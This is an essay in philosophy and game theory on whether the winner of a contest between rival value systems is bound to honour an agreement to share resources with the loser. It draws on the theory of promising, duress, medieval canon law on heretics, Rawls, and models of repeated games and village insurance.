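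A new government can't escape the agreement just by saying that the old one made the promise. It presumably claims the old government's territory, army and lead in the contest as its successor. But it can inherit only what the old government had, and B already had a claim on whatever that government went on to win. In the same way, someone who inherits a mortgaged house doesn't get it free of the mortgage. States generally treat their treaties and debts as surviving a change of government, so the rules of the existing practice also support this argument. The argument doesn't apply if the winner built up its position alone, without inheriting anything from the signatory. If the same institution wins but has changed its values, it can't use the excuse at all, because it made the promise itself.

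B may have changed as well. Defeat could scatter its members, or they could all die before A keeps its promise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the difficulty such cases raise for theories of promising. The assurance theory has trouble with them because the dead can't be disappointed. James Stacey Taylor argues that theories like Owens's also fail, because a dead or absent person can't exercise authority over anyone.

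Hallie Liberto argues that people can accept a promise after the obligation has begun, and her cases include people whom nobody had identified when the promise was made. This offers some help to B's descendants. Albrecht suggests that the promisor can sometimes accept on the other party's behalf, as parents do when they promise a small child a good education. That would be dangerous for B, since a winner that can act for B might soon decide that B has released it. Thomas Hobbes made the same objection to promises people make to themselves, arguing that whoever can bind can also release. B would do better to name an independent trustee in the agreement.

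### Signing under threat of defeat

A might admit that it promised but say it had no real choice. Most philosophers think coerced promises don't bind. Chwang defends this view in *On Coerced Promises*, arguing that such a promise gives the victim no new moral reason to do what they promised.

Fear alone doesn't void a promise, though. Hume compares a badly wounded man who promises to pay a surgeon with a man who promises to pay a robber. Both act from fear, but only the promise to the surgeon binds. Hume attributed the difference to the public interest, since people benefit from being able to hire surgeons but not from being able to pay robbers.

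B resembles the robber in that it was the source of the danger A feared, but A was just as dangerous to B, and each made the other the same promise. Enforcing such promises also seems to be in the public interest. If the threat of defeat always voided them, rivals could never use them to get out of a wasteful race.

Duress is a more plausible excuse if the terms were lopsided. On Forethought's figures, a side with a 99% chance of winning would insist on about 91% of the total. Suppose A was the underdog, promised B 9,100 of the 10,000 units, and then won. A's plea of duress seems to depend on whether B was entitled to carry out its threat. B merely bargained hard if the contest was an election or a commercial rivalry, but it behaved more like the robber if it threatened conquest.

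According to PhilArchive's summary, a 2007 article by Owens distinguishes two explanations of why duress voids A's promise to B. One is that B acted wrongly in getting the promise, and the other is that B wronged A in getting it. These explanations can lead to different conclusions about a race. If racing endangers bystanders, B's threat to race was wrong whatever A was doing, so the first explanation would free A from the promise. Under the second, A has to show that B wronged A in particular, which is hard if A was making the same threat.

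Some philosophers think even coerced promises have consequences. Gilbert imagines a woman who signs a contract with a gun to her head. The woman may decide to sign and fully intend to, so Gilbert sees no reason to deny that she made an agreement. Gilbert thinks all agreements carry obligations of a kind, though not necessarily moral ones. *Promising Under Duress*, by Saprai, reports Shiffrin's different view that a coerced promise gives the coercer no right but can still change what the victim ought to do, at least if the victim proposed it. On that view, an underdog that drafted the 91% offer would have a weaker excuse for breaking it than one that signed an ultimatum.

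Fraud raises similar problems. B might have exaggerated its strength to get better terms. Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics*, thought it clear that a promise doesn't bind if both sides understood it to depend on a statement that turns out to be false. He found it harder to say whether a promise binds if the promisor believed the lie but made the promise unconditionally. A party that suspects its rival of bluffing should therefore write its assumptions into the agreement.

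### How much the promise weighs

Even if the promise binds A, something more important might outweigh it. Philosophers call an obligation pro tanto if it counts in its own right but can be outweighed. Ross (1930), in *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, used the term "prima facie duty" for much the same idea and gave the best-known argument that promises create such duties.

Ross imagines that keeping a promise would do 1,000 units of good for the person he made it to, while breaking it would do 1,001 units of good for someone else. He thinks it would be wrong to break the promise for one extra unit, and that "only a much greater disparity" could justify it. He says the same if the extra unit would go to the person he made the promise to.

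Utilitarians can reply that Ross has left out the effects on trust. He answers with an example that includes them. Suppose keeping the promise does 1,020 units of good, 20 of which come from strengthening trust. Breaking it does 1,051 units of direct good but loses 30 by weakening trust. Breaking the promise still does one unit more good overall, and Ross still thinks one unit isn't enough. He also considers two men dying together with nobody else around. Neither could affect anyone's confidence in promises, but he thinks that if one had made the other a promise, he would still have a duty to keep it.

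Liberman notes that such cases are hard to use as evidence. If the gain from breaking a promise is tiny, nobody can be sure it is real, and if it is large, many non-consequentialists would break the promise too. Ross's example shows at most that a promise has some weight of its own. It doesn't show how much, and Ross offered no formula. He compared judging what one ought to do overall with judging how beautiful a poem is.

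How closely a winner's choice resembles Ross's example depends on how much good it thinks the other side would do. If A thinks B would do 99.9% as much good with each unit as A would, it is choosing between 4,995 and 5,000, and Ross would tell it to share. If A thinks B would do half as much good, reneging does twice as much good as keeping the promise, and Ross doesn't say whether that is enough to justify breaking it.

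Henry Sidgwick thought a promise could require people to put resources to a worse use. In *A Paradox of Promising*, Smith (1997) quotes his example of someone who has promised all he can spare to an undeserving friend, and so has a duty not to give it to a deserving hospital. Many winners will likewise see the losers as undeserving. But Smith thinks people do not always have to keep their promises. She imagines a dean who promises to refurbish a language laboratory but, after unexpected budget cuts, would have to lay off six secretaries to pay for it. In her view, he no longer has to keep his promise.

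Cases like the dean's lead many philosophers to think that moral constraints have a threshold. On this view, a promise binds unless keeping it would cause more than a certain amount of harm or lose more than a certain amount of good. It is hard to settle how high the threshold should be and whether it should rise with the size of the promise. The table applies two thresholds, a fixed 1,000 units and ten times the amount promised, to a linear winner that places no value on what B would do.

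| Total stock | Promised share | Winner's loss | Fixed threshold of 1,000 units | Threshold of ten times the amount promised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 100 | Binds | Binds |
| 10,000 | 50% | 5,000 | Gives way | Binds |
| 10 billion | One millionth | 10,000 | Gives way | Binds |
| 10 billion | 50% | 5 billion | Gives way | Binds |

Raising the fixed threshold doesn't solve the problem, because a large enough stock of resources will always exceed it. The Sun supports more than eight billion people. If promises stopped binding whenever keeping them would mean a million fewer lives, even a promise of a single star could stop binding, provided the winner was confident that it would fill the star's planets with people and that the loser would leave them empty. Any sizeable share of the cosmos would far exceed the threshold.

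A proportional threshold fits everyday promises better. People think a promise to look after a friend's horse is weightier than a promise to look after her thyme. Riedener and Schwind, who give this example in *The Point of Promises*, argue that a promise strengthens and protects a reason that already existed to do something for the other person's sake. On this view, the more B needs its share, the more strongly A's promise binds. Liberman cites two related views. Michael Gill thinks the strength of a promise depends on how much the other party values its being kept, and Nikil Mukerji thinks it depends on how much breaking the promise would harm that party.

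But a proportional threshold can make large promises almost absolute. If A promises a share s of a stock R, and the threshold is k times the amount promised, the promise stops binding A only when keeping it would make A lose more than ksR. A can't lose more than R, so its losses can exceed the threshold only if s is less than 1/k. If k is ten, no loss of resources could release A from a promise of half. A could still be released from a promise of 1% of 10,000 units, for example if it needed those 100 units to prevent a disaster that would destroy more than 1,000. Someone who believes in thresholds because no promise should outweigh a catastrophe may find this as hard to accept as the fixed version.

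Riedener and Schwind suggest a limit on how much a promise can strengthen as the stakes rise. In their example, Georgia promises to help Timothy with logic, and her obligation becomes stronger when he is in danger of failing his exams. But if a terrorist then threatens to kill him unless he solves a difficult problem, her promise doesn't give her an obligation of life-and-death strength. By the same reasoning, a promise to share could be very strong if both sides knew they were bargaining over everything. If they thought they were dividing 10,000 units and the stock turned out to be 10 billion, the promise might not strengthen to match.

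The result also depends on how A measures the amount promised. If A counts units, as in the table, the threshold rises as fast as the winner's loss. If A measures what the share is worth to B, and B's view is diminishing, the threshold rises much more slowly. Half of 10,000 units is worth 3.70 to B and half of 10 billion is worth 9.70, although the linear winner's loss is a million times larger in the second case. A could also measure B's share by A's own values. If A sees no value in anything B would do, ten times the amount promised is still zero, and any gain at all outweighs the promise.

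## Values that deny the losers any claim

Some winners will think the losers would use their share in harmful ways. Suppose the animal welfarists in Tomasik's example win. They agreed to remove only 60% of the suffering animals, so keeping their word means leaving the other 40% to live and die in misery. The welfarists may sincerely believe in keeping promises and still think this promise doesn't require them to allow that suffering.

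A winner is especially likely to reason this way if it holds a totalizing view, on which that view has authority over every use of resources and rival views have no claim of their own. Such a winner can accept that promises bind and still argue for breaking this one, on the grounds that it promised to do something wrong, that nobody can owe the losers anything, or that its cause overrides every contract.

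### Promises to do wrong

Many philosophers think people can promise only what they are free to do. Nobody is free to rob a bank, so on this view a promise to help rob one isn't binding. In *Promises and Conflicting Obligations*, Owens (2016) traces the idea to the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius, who held that no promise can oblige anyone to do what is unlawful "in itself." Owens suspects that Grotius had in mind acts such as eating human flesh, rather than acts that are wrong only because they conflict with another commitment.

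Handing over land or money isn't wrong in itself, so if it is wrong here, that is because of what B will do with it. The welfarists therefore need a further premise, which some value systems include, that nobody may knowingly supply the means for a wrong. Their excuse for breaking the agreement would be stronger if they had promised to breed the suffering animals themselves.

*Promising to Do Wrong* distinguishes promises to steal or kill from promises to do something that is merely less than the best. A winner that thinks B would waste its 5,000 units has made the second kind of promise, and most people wouldn't think that excuses breaking it. An act consequentialist can't make this distinction so easily, because act consequentialism counts anything less than the best as wrong.

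Owens also discusses Judith Jarvis Thomson's suggestion that a wicked promise fails to bind because the other party was at fault for accepting it. Someone who accepts a promise of help with a terrorist plot, for example, is at fault because they know that the plot may kill people. But if I promise to lend you a book and then discover that it belongs to someone else, Thomson thinks the promise still binds me, even though I would have to steal the book to keep my promise. By her test, the agreement would not bind A if B was at fault for accepting a share for its own purposes. A will say that B was at fault, but B sees nothing wrong with those purposes, so their original disagreement remains.

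Owens thinks that even wicked promises can bind. He imagines a getaway driver who loses his nerve before a robbery. If the gang releases him from his promise before he fails to turn up, he should feel relieved that he no longer has to let them down. Owens argues that if the promise had never bound him, he would have had no such wrong to avoid. He leaves open the possibility that some acts are so abhorrent that nobody has a worthwhile interest in being able to demand them.

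Someone who is right to break a promise may still owe the other party something. In another of Owens's examples, someone promises a life-saving drug to one group, then learns that it would save more lives elsewhere. Even if he should save the larger number, he wrongs the people he promised it to, and it makes sense for him to ask for their forgiveness. In a milder case, someone who breaks a lunch date to help a friend move house still owes the other person an explanation and a free lunch.

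By the same reasoning, welfarists who couldn't bear to leave 40% of the animals suffering would still owe the ecologists the nearest acceptable substitute. They might offer forests with large animals, or other resources that the ecologists value as much. They object to one use of the ecologists' share, which doesn't justify keeping the whole share.

### Faith with heretics

Medieval Christians argued for centuries about whether heretics and excommunicated people had any claim to what others had promised them. *Trust Beyond Faith* (Decock, 2016) describes the rules church lawyers worked with. Pope Gregory VII released subjects from their oaths to excommunicated lords and forbade them to remain loyal. A later rule made heretics' property forfeit automatically, although secular rulers could not seize it until a church court convicted the heretic.

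The lawyers disagreed about contracts with excommunicated people. Hostiensis, a thirteenth-century cardinal, thought that such a contract remained valid, but only in favour of the other party. Panormitanus, writing in the fifteenth century, thought that excommunicated creditors kept their claims but couldn't enforce them until the Church lifted the sentence. Until then, he thought, the debtor should leave the money in a sacred place.

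A winner that followed Hostiensis could ignore the agreement now, even though it could have held B to it if B had won. Under Panormitanus's rule, B would keep its claim but could collect only after reconciling itself to the winner's creed. For a value system, that could mean giving up the aims it wanted the resources for.

The best-known case is Jan Hus, a Bohemian preacher who travelled to the Council of Constance in 1414 expecting to face charges of heresy. Sigismund, who ruled the Holy Roman Empire, gave him a safe-conduct under which imperial subjects were to let him "freely to go, stop, tarry, and return." The council imprisoned and condemned him, and he died at the stake on 6 July 1415.

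Historians disagree about whether this broke the promise. Scott's *To Go, Stay, Tarry, and Return* notes that a fifteenth-century chronicle seems to support the view that no safe-conduct could protect a heretic. Other historians defend the council more narrowly, arguing that Sigismund could offer protection only in imperial territory, and not from a church court. Scott replies that Constance was an imperial city. She adds that the council couldn't shed blood and had to return Hus to Sigismund for execution. Sigismund seems to have believed that he could protect Hus. The council also received a protest from 452 nobles.

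The case is weaker evidence for a doctrine of breaking faith with heretics than its reputation suggests, because the council had not made the promise, and part of the dispute was about whether Sigismund could bind the council. Christian rulers also did not generally think that people outside their faith had no claims. Scott, for example, describes safe-conducts that the kings of Aragon issued to Muslims in the thirteenth century.

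Later Catholic writers rejected the doctrine. By the early seventeenth century, merchants of different confessions were trading in the same markets. Decock shows how the Jesuits Francisco Suárez and Martin Becanus defended the claims of heretical and excommunicated creditors. In *On the Duty to Keep Faith with Heretics*, Becanus argued that people must honour promises to Christians of other confessions. He opposed religious freedom in principle but accepted that a prince might have good reasons to allow exceptions. His position shows that someone can think a rival creed has no right to exist and still feel bound by promises to its followers.

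Grotius went further, arguing in *On Good Faith Between Enemies*, a chapter of his 1625 treatise on war and peace, that enemies keep their right to what others have promised them because anyone capable of reason can hold such a right. In another chapter, *On Treaties and on Engagements Made by Delegates Exceeding their Power*, he defended treaties with non-Christians, arguing that natural rights belong to everyone, whatever their religion. Christians had called such alliances "impious" since the early Middle Ages. According to *Grotius's Doctrine of Alliances with Infidels and the Idea of Respublica Christiana*, Grotius based his answer on medieval canon law and theology, so he was appealing to authorities many of his opponents already accepted.

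A totalizing winner might reject all of those authorities, but another of Grotius's arguments relies less on them. He considered the objection that terrible criminals forfeit all their rights, including the right to have promises kept. He replied that anyone who makes a treaty with a criminal has stopped treating him as one and has given up the penalty, since the treaty would otherwise be absurd. Similarly, when A signed the agreement, it treated B as a party that could hold a claim.

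If A never believed this, it signed deceitfully. Owens reports a related suggestion from Seana Shiffrin that people who make wicked promises wrongly present themselves as taking on an obligation they cannot have. If A condemns deceit, it would then have acted wrongly by its own standards. But that was a reason not to sign, and A could admit the deceit and still deny that it owes B anything.

Grotius did let a party withhold what it had promised if the other side owed it just as much, even if that debt was a punishment for an injury. If A won and had a long list of grievances, it could use this rule to cancel B's entire share. But Grotius also held that enemies who negotiate an end to their dispute settle every cause of hostility between them. A could therefore count wrongs that B committed after signing, but not the grievances that the agreement was meant to settle.

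### A cause that overrides every contract

A government can also accept that a contract is valid and gives the other party a claim, and still say that it may cancel the contract. *Letter to President Khamenei* (1988), on the Iran Data Portal, translates a letter that Ayatollah Khomeini, then Iran's supreme leader, wrote on 6 January 1988. Khamenei had suggested in his Friday sermon that the government's authority lay within the limits of divine law. Khomeini answered that government is itself one of the primary laws of Islam and takes precedence over all the secondary ones, even prayer, fasting and pilgrimage. It could therefore void contracts it had made with the people, without their consent, if those contracts were contrary to the good of the nation and Islam. Another translation on the portal calls these contracts "legitimate agreements."

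Khomeini was writing about a government and its own citizens, not about rivals who had agreed to divide a country. Secular governments also do some of the things he gave as examples, such as demolishing a house to build a road, conscripting soldiers and controlling the movement of currency. Many legal systems let the state cancel contracts in the public interest, often with compensation.

The same principle would be much more dangerous in a sharing agreement, because the party that gains from cancelling would also decide whether the cause required it. If that party has a linear view, every unit it hands over is a loss to its cause. The principle would then justify breaking any sharing agreement as soon as the winner had to hand over anything, however little.

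Gilbert gives a reason to think that no government can cancel an agreement on its own authority. The parties make the commitment jointly, so they can only undo it together. In *A Theory of Political Obligation*, she holds that the obligation comes from this joint structure, so it exists even if the parties' goal is immoral. On this view, A cannot cancel the agreement without B, even if A has won and its cause is important.

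A totalizing winner could reply that the agreement binds it but the cause matters more, and Gilbert accepts that obligations of this kind can be outweighed. On her theory, though, the winner can't treat the obligation as having disappeared. She contrasts agreements with the duty to help a child who has broken an arm. If someone nearby then has a heart attack, there is no longer a duty to help the child immediately. But someone who has agreed to go to a party, and stays away to save a life, still breaks the agreement, though rightly. A winner who breaks the agreement for its cause has to justify the breach to the losers, and may owe them something for it.

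Some philosophers will find this kind of obligation too strange to accept. Gilbert thinks moral requirements alone couldn't explain why a promise binds whatever its content, or why the other party has a special right to demand that it be kept. *The Bounds of Morality* (2018) disputes this. If ordinary morality can explain both, a winner could reject Gilbert's theory of joint commitments and still have to accept that its agreement with B binds it.

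### Objections the winner had when it signed

The welfarists knew before the contest what the ecologists wanted the habitats for, because the two sides were negotiating about it. They can't treat it as a discovery after they have won. If they thought some uses of the share were intolerable, they could have asked for a clause excluding those uses.

Medieval rulers did write such clauses. In 1365, Peter IV of Aragon gave a prisoner a safe-conduct that would lapse if, among other things, he became a heretic, a counterfeiter or a traitor. Scott points out that Hus's safe-conduct contained no exception for heresy, even though it was clear from the start that the council might declare him a heretic.

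A promise to do something wrong isn't always worth keeping, even if the person who made it knew it was wrong at the time. A hired killer, for example, still shouldn't commit the murder. But when A signed, it accepted that B might use half of the resources badly in order to avoid a race that might leave B using nearly all of them badly. If A signed in good faith, its values allowed it to weigh B's conduct against other things, rather than requiring it to prevent that conduct no matter what.

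Some parties couldn't make that trade in good faith. Suppose A has a linear view and thinks B's use of resources does harm. The table uses the worked example, in which the odds are even and a race destroys 2,000 of the 10,000 units. The last column assumes B would share if it won.

| Value to A of each unit B holds | Race | Agreement that both sides keep | A signs, but reneges if it wins |
|---|---|---|---|
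| 0 | 4,000 | 5,000 | 7,500 |
| −0.5 | 2,000 | 2,500 | 6,250 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 5,000 |
| −2 | −4,000 | −5,000 | 2,500 |

A is tempted to renege in every row, but in the first two it also gains from an agreement that both sides keep. At −1 this gain disappears, because by A's values the units a race destroys would have done as much harm in B's hands as good in A's. Below −1, A would rather see resources destroyed than divided. If it signs anyway, it probably expects to cheat, unless it has another reason to want peace, such as protecting bystanders. A party with a diminishing view might still sign honestly, because the agreement also insures it against ending up with almost nothing. B therefore has most to fear from a rival with a linear view that detests B's values but is eager to sign.

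### Truces and shared principles

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls used the term "modus vivendi" for an agreement that lasts only as long as neither side is strong enough to break it. His main example was religious toleration in sixteenth-century Europe. Catholics and Protestants both thought a ruler should uphold the true religion and suppress heresy, so either side would have ended toleration if it had become dominant.

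Rawls contrasted a mere truce with an overlapping consensus, in which each side supports the same arrangement for moral reasons drawn from its own view. His test was whether each side would still support the arrangement if that side became dominant. A sharing agreement always faces this test, because nobody has to hand anything over until one side has won. A truce might prevent a race for a while, but it gives the losers no reason to expect their share.

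Rawls thought that a truce could develop into a consensus as people lived under it and came to value it. Rivals in a short contest may not have time for that. They may also need less than the consensus he hoped for, in which citizens accept one another as free and equal. Becanus didn't offer Protestants that acceptance, but a principle of his own required Catholics to keep promises to them whether or not they stayed strong.

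In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls argued that people choosing the basic principles of their society, without knowing what place they will have in it, must not agree to terms they couldn't honour if the worst happened. He used this point against utilitarianism, which might require some of them to accept worse lives so that others could gain more. He called the difficulty of honouring such terms the strains of commitment.

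In a sharing agreement, the greatest strain falls on the winner, who has to give up half of what it controls to people who may use it badly. Losing is painful but requires little of the loser. If A signed knowing that it could never bear to give up that half, Rawls's argument implies that it signed in bad faith. The argument is much weaker support for the claim that A has a reason to share now, so it is mainly useful before anyone signs.

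Each party should therefore imagine that it has won, that nobody can force it to share, and that the losers will use their share in the worst way the agreement allows. It should then look for a principle it already holds that would still require it to hand over the share. The principle has to cover people the party regards as heretics or criminals, and it must not let the party's leaders cancel the agreement whenever doing so would help their cause. A party that can't find such a principle shouldn't sign on those terms, but it might be able to accept a smaller share for the losers or limits on how they use their share. The ecologists, for example, might give up most of the insects if they could keep the forests and the large animals.

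Each side should also apply the test to its rival. If B signs with a party that follows Hostiensis's rule, only B would keep the agreement, so B will have to share if it wins and will get almost nothing if it loses. B would therefore do better to race. On the linear view, signing is worth about 2,500 units to B, compared with 4,000 for racing. On the diminishing view, signing is worth 1.85, compared with 1.95 for racing.

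## Rewards and penalties that remain after victory

A winner whose principles don't require it to share may still do so if breaking the agreement would leave it worse off later. This is clearest when A and B will compete again and A could be the weaker party next time.

Suppose the contest for 10,000 units repeats. In each round, an even draw decides which of the two is temporarily able to take everything, and the agreement requires that party to hand over half. If either of them ever keeps the whole stock, they race in every later round. Let d be the discounted chance of another round, which is the chance that it comes multiplied by how much A cares about it compared with the present one. If another round is 90% likely and A cares about it 95% as much, d is 0.855. The combined weight of all later rounds is d + d² + d³ and so on, which adds up to d/(1 − d). The stronger party therefore has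 a self-interested reason to share if

gain from reneging now ≤ d/(1 − d) × what cooperation adds in each later round.

On the diminishing view, A gains 0.30 by keeping everything. Cooperation adds about 1.75 in each later round, because an even split is worth 3.70 and a race is worth 1.95, so the condition holds if d is at least about 0.15. On the linear view, A gains 5,000 units by reneging, and cooperation adds only about 1,000 per round. A therefore needs the equivalent of five more rounds of cooperation to make up for the forgone gain, which requires d to be at least about 0.83. If races destroyed nothing, a linear party would gain nothing from cooperation and would renege however long the future was.

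A party needs less at stake in the future to keep a smaller promise. A linear party with a d of 0.5 will hand over at most about 1,000 units. If it promised only 1% of the stock, and that still prevented the race, a d of 0.09 would be enough.

The threat to race forever may be hard to believe, because racing hurts B too, and after a breach both sides would do better to forgive and start again. On the diminishing view this hardly matters, because the required d rises only from 0.15 to 0.17 if A expects B to forgive it after one round of racing. But a linear A would accept losing 1,000 units in one round of racing to gain 5,000 now, so B would have to keep racing for at least six rounds to deter it.

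If A's victory is final, there are no more rounds and d is zero. The right-hand side of the condition is then also zero, so any gain from reneging is enough reason to renege. This is true on both views and for every share, including one millionth.

### Insurance without courts

Economists developed this kind of reasoning to explain why poor farmers help each other through bad harvests when no court would make them. Coate and Ravallion (1993), in *Reciprocity without Commitment*, modelled two self-interested households with independent incomes and described the best arrangement they could sustain without enforcement. Kocherlakota (1993), in *Efficient Bilateral Risk Sharing without Commitment*, explains that someone would give to a person he cares nothing about because anyone who is rich now "is sure to be poor again sometime in the future" and will want help then.

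In Kocherlakota's model, the worst credible punishment is that each person lives on their own income forever, which corresponds to permanent racing in the example above. Equal sharing is possible only if a lifetime of half shares is at least as good as one period with the highest possible income followed by a lifetime alone. This condition fails in his example, where two people toss a coin each period for the whole harvest, the value of food to each grows with the square root of the amount, and each cares half as much about the next period as about the present one. They would have to care about 59% as much for equal sharing to last. Even if they can't sustain equal sharing, they may still be able to share part of the harvest.

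Kocherlakota also shows that equal sharing becomes easier if people are more patient, dislike risk more, or face larger swings in income within the same range. The last two results imply that people share most reliably when being on their own would be worst for them. The economist Fafchamps observes something similar in preindustrial societies, where mutual help tends to emerge if survival is very uncertain without it. He quotes the anthropologist Evans-Pritchard: "It is scarcity not sufficiency that makes people generous." A party that has permanently won 10,000 units does not face this kind of uncertainty or scarcity.

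*Informal Insurance Arrangements in Village Economies* (Ligon, Thomas and Worrall, 1997) tests the theory on data collected from three villages in southern India between 1975 and 1984. In the model, a household that breaks the arrangement loses all future insurance and may also face social stigma. In a simple version with two households, the best arrangement resembles a loan that the lender sometimes forgives, since a household that helps today gains a claim to receive help later. The model applies even if households don't live forever, as long as they believe the arrangement has some chance of continuing.

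In all three villages, models in which households could leave the sharing arrangement explained villagers' consumption better than a model of full insurance did. But Ligon and colleagues found that their own model predicted more sharing than took place. So the temptation to keep a good harvest seems to limit sharing even among neighbours who will need each other again, and something else seems to limit it further. The villages are a favourable case for sharing because a farmer can't use a good harvest to make sure that he never has a bad one, whereas the winner of a contest between value systems can use its victory to make sure that it never loses.

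### When the same party keeps winning

So far each round has begun with an even draw, but in many contests a party that wins once is more likely to win again. The table shows the smallest d at which A has reason to hand over half after turning out stronger in the present round.

| A's chance of being the stronger party in each later round | Diminishing view | Linear view |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.15 | 0.83 |
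| 60% | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| 70% | 0.24 | No d is enough |
| 90% | 0.62 | No d is enough |
| 95% | No d is enough | No d is enough |

A party that expects to stay in power has little use for an agreement that benefits it when it is weak. Acemoglu, Golosov and Tsyvinski reach the same conclusion about governments in *Power Fluctuations and Political Economy* (2009). In their model, the most efficient arrangements are easier to sustain when power changes hands often, because frequent turnover encourages groups to compromise. They point out that this contradicts the common belief that a stable ruling group does less damage to the economy.

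Rules that limit what the stronger party can do may not protect the losers. *A Theory of Political Compromise*, by Dixit, Grossman and Gul, studies two parties that divide a fixed sum in every period, with the party in power having the final say. The published version, *The Dynamics of Political Compromise*, reports that requiring a supermajority for decisions can lead to less compromise.

In the running example, suppose a constitution guarantees the weaker party 1,000 units in every round, whether or not the sharing agreement survives. Reneging becomes slightly less tempting because the stronger party can take only 9,000 units. But the guarantee also makes a breakdown much less frightening. If the winner of a race gets 7,000 units and the loser gets 1,000, a race is now worth 3.42 on the diminishing view rather than 1.95, so the d needed to sustain an even split rises from 0.15 to 0.48.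 Rivals who expect to take turns in power may therefore share less if they have a safety net. But if one of them is about to win for good, the safety net is worth far more to the loser than the threat of a race that will never take place, provided the constitution outlasts the victory.

### Why the weaker side may attack first

B can see that A will have no reason to share after a final victory, and may decide to fight while it still has a chance. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Returning good for good and harm for harm can't help them, however much they care about the future, because the one who is betrayed won't survive to retaliate.

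Most shifts in power between states are less drastic, but they raise a similar difficulty. A state that is growing stronger can't commit itself not to demand more later. Fearon stresses that the declining state may go to war because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect an attack. In 1914, for example, German leaders worried that a more powerful Russia would pursue an aggressive policy in the Balkans and destabilise Austria-Hungary. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but Fearon thinks such a promise would have been so obviously unenforceable that it wasn't worth proposing.

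Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out how large a shift in power must be to cause a war. His result can be applied to the running example if A and B have linear views, care a great deal about the future, and divide 10,000 units in every round. A war destroys 2,000 units per round and gives the victor the remaining 8,000 for ever. At even odds, fighting now is worth 4,000 units per round to B. If B waits until A's chance of winning has risen to 70%, it must offer A at least 5,600 units to keep the peace and can keep 4,400 for itself, so waiting is better. If A's chance will rise to 80%, B will have to offer 6,400 units and keep only 3,600, so it does better to fight at once.

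The turning point is a rise of 25 percentage points. More generally, Powell finds that bargaining breaks down if the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the parties' joint gain from avoiding a fight. He shows that the same condition explains wars that begin because striking first brings a large advantage, and wars over land that would make its owner stronger. A series of small concessions of land need not lead to war if each one changes the balance of power only slightly, but a single concession that changes it abruptly, such as a mountain pass, can.

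A final victory is the largest possible shift in power. If the odds are even today and A will have won completely tomorrow, the shift is 50 percentage points, twice what it takes to make B attack. The LessWrong post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's argument to states competing to build superintelligence and concludes that there is a significant risk of war before any of them succeeds.

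This gives A a strong reason to make its promise believable, but only while B can still hurt it. Fearon notes that rising states have sometimes acted on such a reason. In the classical European balance of power, when one state gained territory, the others expected compensating gains. The growing state sometimes allowed them, which gave the others less cause to attack it. A rising state that makes such concessions may be generous, or it may only want to avoid attack until it is stronger. B can't tell A's motive from the concessions alone, because A would make them in either case. B learns more from concessions that A could not easily take back.

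### Who could still punish the winner

Even if B can do nothing, others may still be able to reward or punish A, starting with A's own supporters. In *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, Myerson (2008) notes that leaders who have won power are tempted to deny what they owe to the people who helped them win it. A leader whom nobody can judge will therefore find it hard to recruit supporters in the first place. In Myerson's model, he can do better by organising his supporters into a court that could bring him down if he cheats one of them.

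Such a court protects the supporters, and they may be glad to see the leader cheat somebody else. Suppose A's side consists of ten equal factions, each of which will get 500 units if A keeps the agreement with B and 1,000 if A breaks it. The factions would gain from the breach, but they might oppose it for fear that a leader who broke his word to B would later do the same to them. If a faction that loses out is left with 1 unit, a faction with a diminishing view should oppose the breach if it thinks the breach would raise its own chance of losing out by more than about 10 percentage points. A faction with a linear view should oppose it only if the increase is more than about 50 points.

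How worried A's factions should be depends on why A wants to renege. If A's leaders say that the losers are heretics, factions of true believers may feel quite safe. If the leaders say that no promise binds a government once it is strong enough, every faction has reason to fear that promises made to it will be broken too. B can improve its position before the contest ends by giving some of A's factions a stake in B's share, through joint businesses or trade that would stop if B got nothing.

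Research on village insurance suggests that this may not be enough. *Risk Sharing in Village Economies Revisited* (2015) allows households to leave the village's insurance arrangement in groups rather than one at a time. In its model, the groups that can hold together are much smaller than a typical village, because households that leave together can go on insuring each other, while a household that leaves alone loses all its insurance. A's factions could likewise drop B and continue to share risks with each other.

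Internal rivalries may also make a breach more likely. Powell describes a domestic version of the commitment problem, in which a faction goes to war because winning makes it more likely to stay in power, even though its country as a whole would do better to settle. A governing faction that fears its domestic rivals could seize B's share for the same reason, even if most people on A's side would rather keep the agreement.

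A may also need partners that took no part in the agreement, such as neutral states or trading companies. These partners can penalize a breach only if they find out about it, regard it as a sign of how A would treat them, and have something to offer that A can't take by force. A final winner has no future wars in which it would need allies, unlike a government that violates an alliance. Fearon notes that reputations can form if parties expect to meet again often enough in similar enough situations, but a winner divides everything with a defeated rival only once.

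The winner, A, might also be wrong to think that it is the strongest party. A party of equal or greater power could appear later, learn how A treated B, and treat A the same way. Suppose that this would leave A with 1 unit if A had reneged. A linear winner should keep a promise of half the stock only if reneging carries more than about a 50% chance of this outcome. For a winner with a diminishing view, the threshold is about 7.5%. If the promise was 1% of the stock, the thresholds fall to 1% and about 0.1%.

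Those last figures are low enough that a cautious winner might think they are met. But q should include only outsiders who would treat A worse for reneging than for keeping its word. A powerful stranger could just as easily share A's opinion of B and resent A for handing over the 5,000 units, so A has to weigh that risk against the risk of being punished for reneging. Very powerful outsiders also have less need of trustworthy partners, so they have less reason to look into A's past. Since nobody can be certain of being the strongest, this reason to keep the agreement never quite disappears. It may be enough to support small shares, but it is too speculative for B to rely on for a half share.

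### Penalties arranged in advance

If nobody is likely to punish the winner, the parties can try to create a penalty while the outcome is still open. A penalty that works only some of the time can be enough to bring cautious rivals to an agreement, although it will leave many losers with nothing. Suppose B will share if it wins but doesn't know whether A would. On the diminishing view, signing is better for B than racing if B thinks there is at least a 6% chance that A would share. On the linear view, the chance has to be at least 60%.

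Ord suggests that people who trade favours on moral grounds could each put money in escrow and forfeit it if they break the deal. He compares this with contract law, which makes an actor pay if he refuses to make a film he signed up for, but doesn't force him to make it. A deposit has to be large compared with the gain from cheating, and the sharing agreement doesn't allow this because neither side can deposit winnings it doesn't have yet. In Forethought's version of the example, each side has only 10 units before the contest, and forfeiting those won't deter a winner that stands to gain 5,000.

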